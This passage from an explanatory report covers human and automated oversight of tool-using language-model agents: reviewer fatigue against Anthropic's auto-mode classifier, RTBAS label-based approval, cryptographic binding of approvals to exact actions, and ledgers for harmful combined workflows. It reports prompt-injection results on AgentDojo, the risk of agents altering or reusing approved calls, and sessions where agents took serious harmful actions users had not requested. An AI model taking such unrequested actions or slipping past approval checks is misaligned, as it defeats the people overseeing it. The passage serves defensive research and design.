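The results also show that a tired person may add little to a monitor. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall detection rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

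Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and an operator should not assume people review an action carefully before they click a confirmation button. A recruiter deciding on an application has a different task, so the company would have to measure her performance separately.

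### RTBAS: asking only when the labels forbid a call

One response to fatigue is to ask fewer questions. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses labels like those in provenance tracking to decide when a person is needed. Suppose the assistant has read an applicant's letter and a salary record, and a recruiter then asks it to email the applicant her interview time.

1. A screener picks out the passages that the next step depends on, here the recruiter's request, the calendar and the applicant's registered address. The screener is either another language model or a small neural network that uses measurements of a model's attention.
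2. The software combines the labels of those passages.
3. It hides every passage with a more restrictive label from the agent, so the letter and the salary disappear from its input.
4. The agent writes the email, and the software compares the combined label with the email tool's policy. If the policy permits the call, the email goes out without a question. Otherwise the user decides.

If the screener overlooks a passage with a more restrictive label, the agent cannot read it, so the task may fail but the passage does not leak. If the screener selects too much, the user gets an unnecessary question.

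On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It did not track one possible injection in text that counted as trusted because the user had written it. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell by about 10% with the language-model screener and 7% with the neural network. In the Slack workplace, where many tasks require acting on untrusted web pages, the agents completed only 22% and 33% of tasks. The researchers skipped every forbidden call instead of simulating a user's answer, so the test does not measure how well people respond to RTBAS's questions.

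A privacy test comes closer to measuring the burden on users, though it had only 37 handmade tasks. Asking before every call produced needless questions in 11 cases (29.7%), compared with three (8.1%) for RTBAS with the language-model screener. RTBAS failed to ask when it should have in four cases (10.8%). It completed 40% of the tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if she approved every one, so her decisions still mattered a great deal.

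### What was approved may differ from what runs

A careful approval can still fail if the system later does something the person did not approve. The person may have seen a summary that left out a recipient. The agent may change the call after approval, or use one approval twice. Circumstances may also change before the system acts. For example, a recruiter approves a rejection at 10:00, a colleague withdraws the review at 10:05, and the email tool sends the letter at 10:10.

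*Approval Laundering* (2026) notes that CaMeL asks the user to confirm calls that violate its policy, but does not specify a credential that ties the confirmation to one later call. Following KITA, a system for approval by several reviewers, the paper proposes keeping the keys that sign approvals outside the language model's process. This is separation of duty in software, because a model without the key cannot forge an approval.

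Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, addresses changes between approval and execution, a problem known as commit-time consistency. When someone approves an action, the software issues a code

τ = MACₖ(a, π(z), n),

where a is the exact action, π(z) is a list of the facts that justified it, and n is a number that can be used only once. The facts include who asked, on whose authority and under which version of the policy. MAC stands for message authentication code, which nobody can forge without the secret key k. Immediately before execution, the software computes the action and the facts again, compares them with the code, and marks n as used. If anything relevant has changed, the action does not run.

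Shu tested this on 10,302 proposed actions, with a separate program changing the circumstances after approval. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

| What the software checks | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 100% |
| Only that the action is unchanged | 60.5% |
| Only that the authority and circumstances are unchanged | 39.0% |
| Both, immediately before execution | 0% |

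All 5,899 valid actions ran in every set-up. The result was worse on another group's test suite, where 25% of 2,560 attacks still caused an invalid action. Most of the successful attacks involved facts that Shu's list left out, such as where the data came from. The code also cannot correct a bad approval. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 1.6% with and without the code.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach but also covers content that the receiving software will interpret, such as a script. Approval to run a file would then apply only to the instructions the file contained when somebody approved it.

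Even if a person approves each exact action, the actions may cause harm in combination. A recruiter could approve copying a pay report to a shared folder and, an hour later, approve giving an outside agency access to that folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks how earlier actions contribute to the pending one and shows the reviewer their combined effect. In this case, the recruiter would see in the second request that the agency will receive the pay report. According to the paper, the ledger's monitor sharply reduced the number of harmful effects when it could block actions.

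### A person's approval or fixed limits

Developers and researchers disagree about how often a person should be involved. Those who favor human approval argue that nobody can write every rule in advance and that somebody should answer for a consequential decision. The user may also know things that no monitor can observe. Anthropic's classifier failed mostly when judging whether the user had consented, which the user could have settled immediately. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

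Those who prefer fixed limits point out that frequent permission requests make people less careful and prevent useful work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a user cannot start a large task and walk away if the assistant keeps asking for permission. People also switch off checks that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests disabled, so a strict approval rule may leave many users with no check.

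Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is hard to interpret because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The disagreement is largely about what a person can add to a particular decision. A recruiter asked to approve an email to an outside address has little information that the policy engine lacks, and she will see many such requests. A fixed limit works better there and for salary data generally. Deciding whether a career break matters for a particular job takes judgement, and she may have far more relevant knowledge than the software has. It therefore makes sense to enforce exact rules in code and reserve human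 approval for decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and within the reviewer's knowledge.

The company's rule on rejections requires a person, so no classifier can satisfy it. The recruiter should read the application before she sees the score and the assistant's recommendation, or she is likely to repeat their errors. Reviewing 200 applications at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, but a recruiter with two hours has only 36 seconds per applicant. The company can test whether the reviews work by adding a few invented applications with obviously wrong recommendations and counting how many the recruiters catch.
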